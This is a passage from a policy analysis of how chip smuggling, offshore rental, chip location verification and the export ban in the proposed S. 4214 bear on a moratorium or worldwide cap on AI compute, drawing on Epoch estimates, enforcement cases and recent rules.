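Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each seemed to handle. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close. The first method is uncertain mainly because Epoch thinks investigators may have detected anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of smuggling. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000,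 but that analysis and Epoch's both draw on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, so they aren't fully independent.

Epoch's percentages also imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, and that the world had about 22 million, more than the 15 million reported in January 2026. The table uses these figures to estimate what share of the blocked chips smugglers replaced. The estimate depends on how much of the world's compute China would have had without the controls, which nobody knows.

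| China's assumed share without controls | H100-equivalents blocked | Share replaced by smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 million | 66% |
| 15% | 2.1 million | 31% |
| 20% | 3.2 million | 21% |

These rates are in the same broad range as the estimates for Singapore's freeze. They exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad and any extra chips China made because of the controls. On this evidence, keeping chips out of a country is not clearly easier than stopping its neighbors from building data centers.

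Smuggling would undermine a worldwide cap less than it undermines export controls. In 2025 smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China, roughly 3 percent of the AI computing capacity the world added that year. All of those chips came from legal production, so a cap on production would shrink the supply available to smugglers. But scarcity would make smuggling more profitable, and smuggled chips can already sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

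### What the enforcement cases reveal about inspections

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

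Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites found only about 86,000, according to reporting that Epoch cites. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang added that chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let inspectors look in every box.

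McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Huang could not or would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire also describes a gap in the law that lets suppliers sell AI chips to Chinese firms in the United States without a license.

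American prosecutors have brought at least five cases against 14 defendants (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). In the largest case, over servers made by Super Micro Computer, a compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw nonworking dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that a broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts, and a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty.

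Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would face the same tricks. They would need to switch machines on and confirm the identity of individual chips, rather than just count boxes or read labels. Smugglers also use several routes at once. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips were still reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

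### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips in other countries without breaking American law. Epoch leaves rented compute out of its estimate, so its figures understate how much Chinese developers could use.

A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this gap. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those five countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).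 The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that Brazil was most likely included because of a project under construction at the port of Pecém.

Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need a license for the five countries, though their suppliers must report the shipments. If Congress paused construction at home but left these rules unchanged, an American company could send its chips to its own campus in Johor.

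The rule is too new to have a measurable effect, and a later administration could reverse it. The same agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had moved in the other direction in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Under the new policy, shipments of a chip to China and Macau could reach half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Once those chips are in China, American officials have little ability to check who uses them, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes.

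Congress may make some of the restrictions harder to reverse. McGuire expects it to pass three measures by the end of 2026. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would codify limits on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

### China's own chips

*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, and that Nvidia's share fell to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022. These figures support Purser's view that American leverage is eroding, but they are weak evidence about how many chips China can make. Chinese companies' market share rises when a foreign competitor can't sell, even if they make no more chips than before.

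China's government can also speed up the shift to Chinese chips. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that it could approve imports selectively, or require companies that want American chips to buy Chinese ones as well. If the United States offered more chips in return for a Chinese promise to limit compute, the offer would be worth less each year that Chinese factories improved.

The MATCH Act, another bill McGuire describes, would restrict the equipment China needs to make chips. It would ban all exports of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines to China. These are an older type than the company's most advanced machines. Machines already in China would keep working, so the bill would slow Chinese production more than stop it.

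### Checking where chips are

Officials could find missing chips sooner if the chips reported their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on signal delay. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies with an authenticated identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. A message from Singapore to Shenzhen and back, about 5,200 kilometers in all, takes at least 17 milliseconds, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. A smuggler could add delay but not remove it, so faking a nearby location would require copying the chip's secret identity.

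Tracking chips is probably practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster they could do it, although their trade association had called such requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster sponsors the tracking bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing. Transformer cites an estimate that updating the chips' software might cost less than $1 million. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It finds the cost of a whole system feasible but "non-trivial", and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs but warns of significant shortcomings.

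Location checks can't locate a chip that is still in its box and not powered on. They also don't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia returns the same location whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company is renting it.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reports that lawmakers are negotiating it as part of the annual defense bill. The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and would let it choose periodic audits over signal checks. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that predictable audits let owners move things beforehand, a risk illustrated by the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. The requirement covers only exports and transfers abroad, so it would not give inspectors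 the count of chips in American data centers that they would need to enforce a domestic compute cap.

### Whether the export ban in S. 4214 would stop leakage

S. 4214 would restrict far more than the current controls. Its export ban would apply to almost every country at first, and the Senate text makes no exception for American companies' own sites abroad. A company that could not build in Ohio could not ship the chips to Johor instead. Since the bill also bars upgrades at home, Nvidia would have very few lawful buyers for new AI chips. If officials could enforce the ban, it would stop most of the leakage that economists would expect from a pause on buildings alone.

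Building could still continue in several ways:

- A country could pass laws comparable to the safeguards in the bill and import chips again. It would not have to pause its own construction, so it could build while the American moratorium continued.
- Owners abroad could keep using the chips they have. The bill bans transfers within a country, but the smuggling cases show how hard it is for American officials to police these.
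- Chinese companies could install domestic chips. The ban apparently does not cover the machines that make chips.
- Other governments could refuse to cooperate. TSMC fabricates Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the ban would rely on American rules that reach some foreign-made goods, and on Taiwan's willingness to go along with them.

China could probably build the most. According to Epoch, it had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while the rest of the world had about 20 million. If China then doubled its stock every year while nobody else added any, it would match the rest of the world in about three and a half years. Doubling would be difficult because about a third of its 2025 stock was smuggled, and smuggling would become harder if legal exports stopped.

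A one-year American pause would therefore not give China a lead in total compute, but a pause as long as California's nuclear moratorium might. A Chinese company could catch up in model quality much sooner, within 6 to 12 months by the estimates described earlier, because training a leading model takes only a small part of the world's compute.

### Replacing chips in existing halls

If a pause allowed upgrades, compute could grow without new buildings. Epoch's figures imply that one Nvidia B200 provides about as much compute as 2.5 H100s. It also draws more power, up to about 1,000 watts compared with 700 for an H100, so an operator who replaced H100s with B200s on the same power supply would get about 75 percent more compute.

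Suppose every operator achieved that gain during a two-year pause on buildings. On the growth assumptions used earlier, additions over those two years would have equaled about 5.9 times the starting stock without the pause, so upgrades would provide about 13 percent of that growth. The true share would probably be smaller, because operators would not replace chips they had just bought, and some older halls can't cool the newest machines.

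The replaced chips would still work, and if their owners sold them to companies with spare power in other countries, they could add more compute than the upgrades did. A pause that allowed upgrades would need to control used chips too, as the export ban in S. 4214 would.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, according to Axios. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterward that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government has agreed to limit compute.

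The Commerce Department issued its rule on offshore rental three days before that meeting was due, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The United States thus limits compute mainly to stay ahead of China, while it keeps building at home. A joint limit would instead require each country to accept inspections of its own data centers.

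The findings in S. 4214 quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as favoring a slowdown if other countries took part. The two executives risk little by saying so while no such agreement is close. Still, their statements suggest that the companies would put up less resistance to a treaty covering both countries than to a pause in the United States alone.

### Whether anyone would use the time

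Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if officials use it to collect data, make companies more open, and bring legislators, industry and residents together. Purser proposes AI safety measures that need no moratorium: a national safety institute that can require companies to submit their most advanced models for evaluation, stricter chip controls, and protection for whistleblowers.

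Supporters of a pause can reply that companies have little reason to accept such measures while they can keep building. Under a moratorium, delay costs them money, so they have a reason to provide information and help Congress reach a deal. In Texas, for example, only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their data center plans, according to Depp. Governor Abbott's order then made grid access depend on disclosure. Depp would identify serious projects through deposits and construction deadlines, which would also put pressure on developers without stopping all of them.

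The older moratoria suggest that this bargaining power works when companies can supply what the government wants. Oil companies could do so after the 2010 spill, but California's utilities could not. AI companies could quickly give inspectors access to their models and data centers, but they may not be able to prove that a much more capable system would be safe. Officials also have to finish their own work, which New York's had not done when the state's mining moratorium expired.
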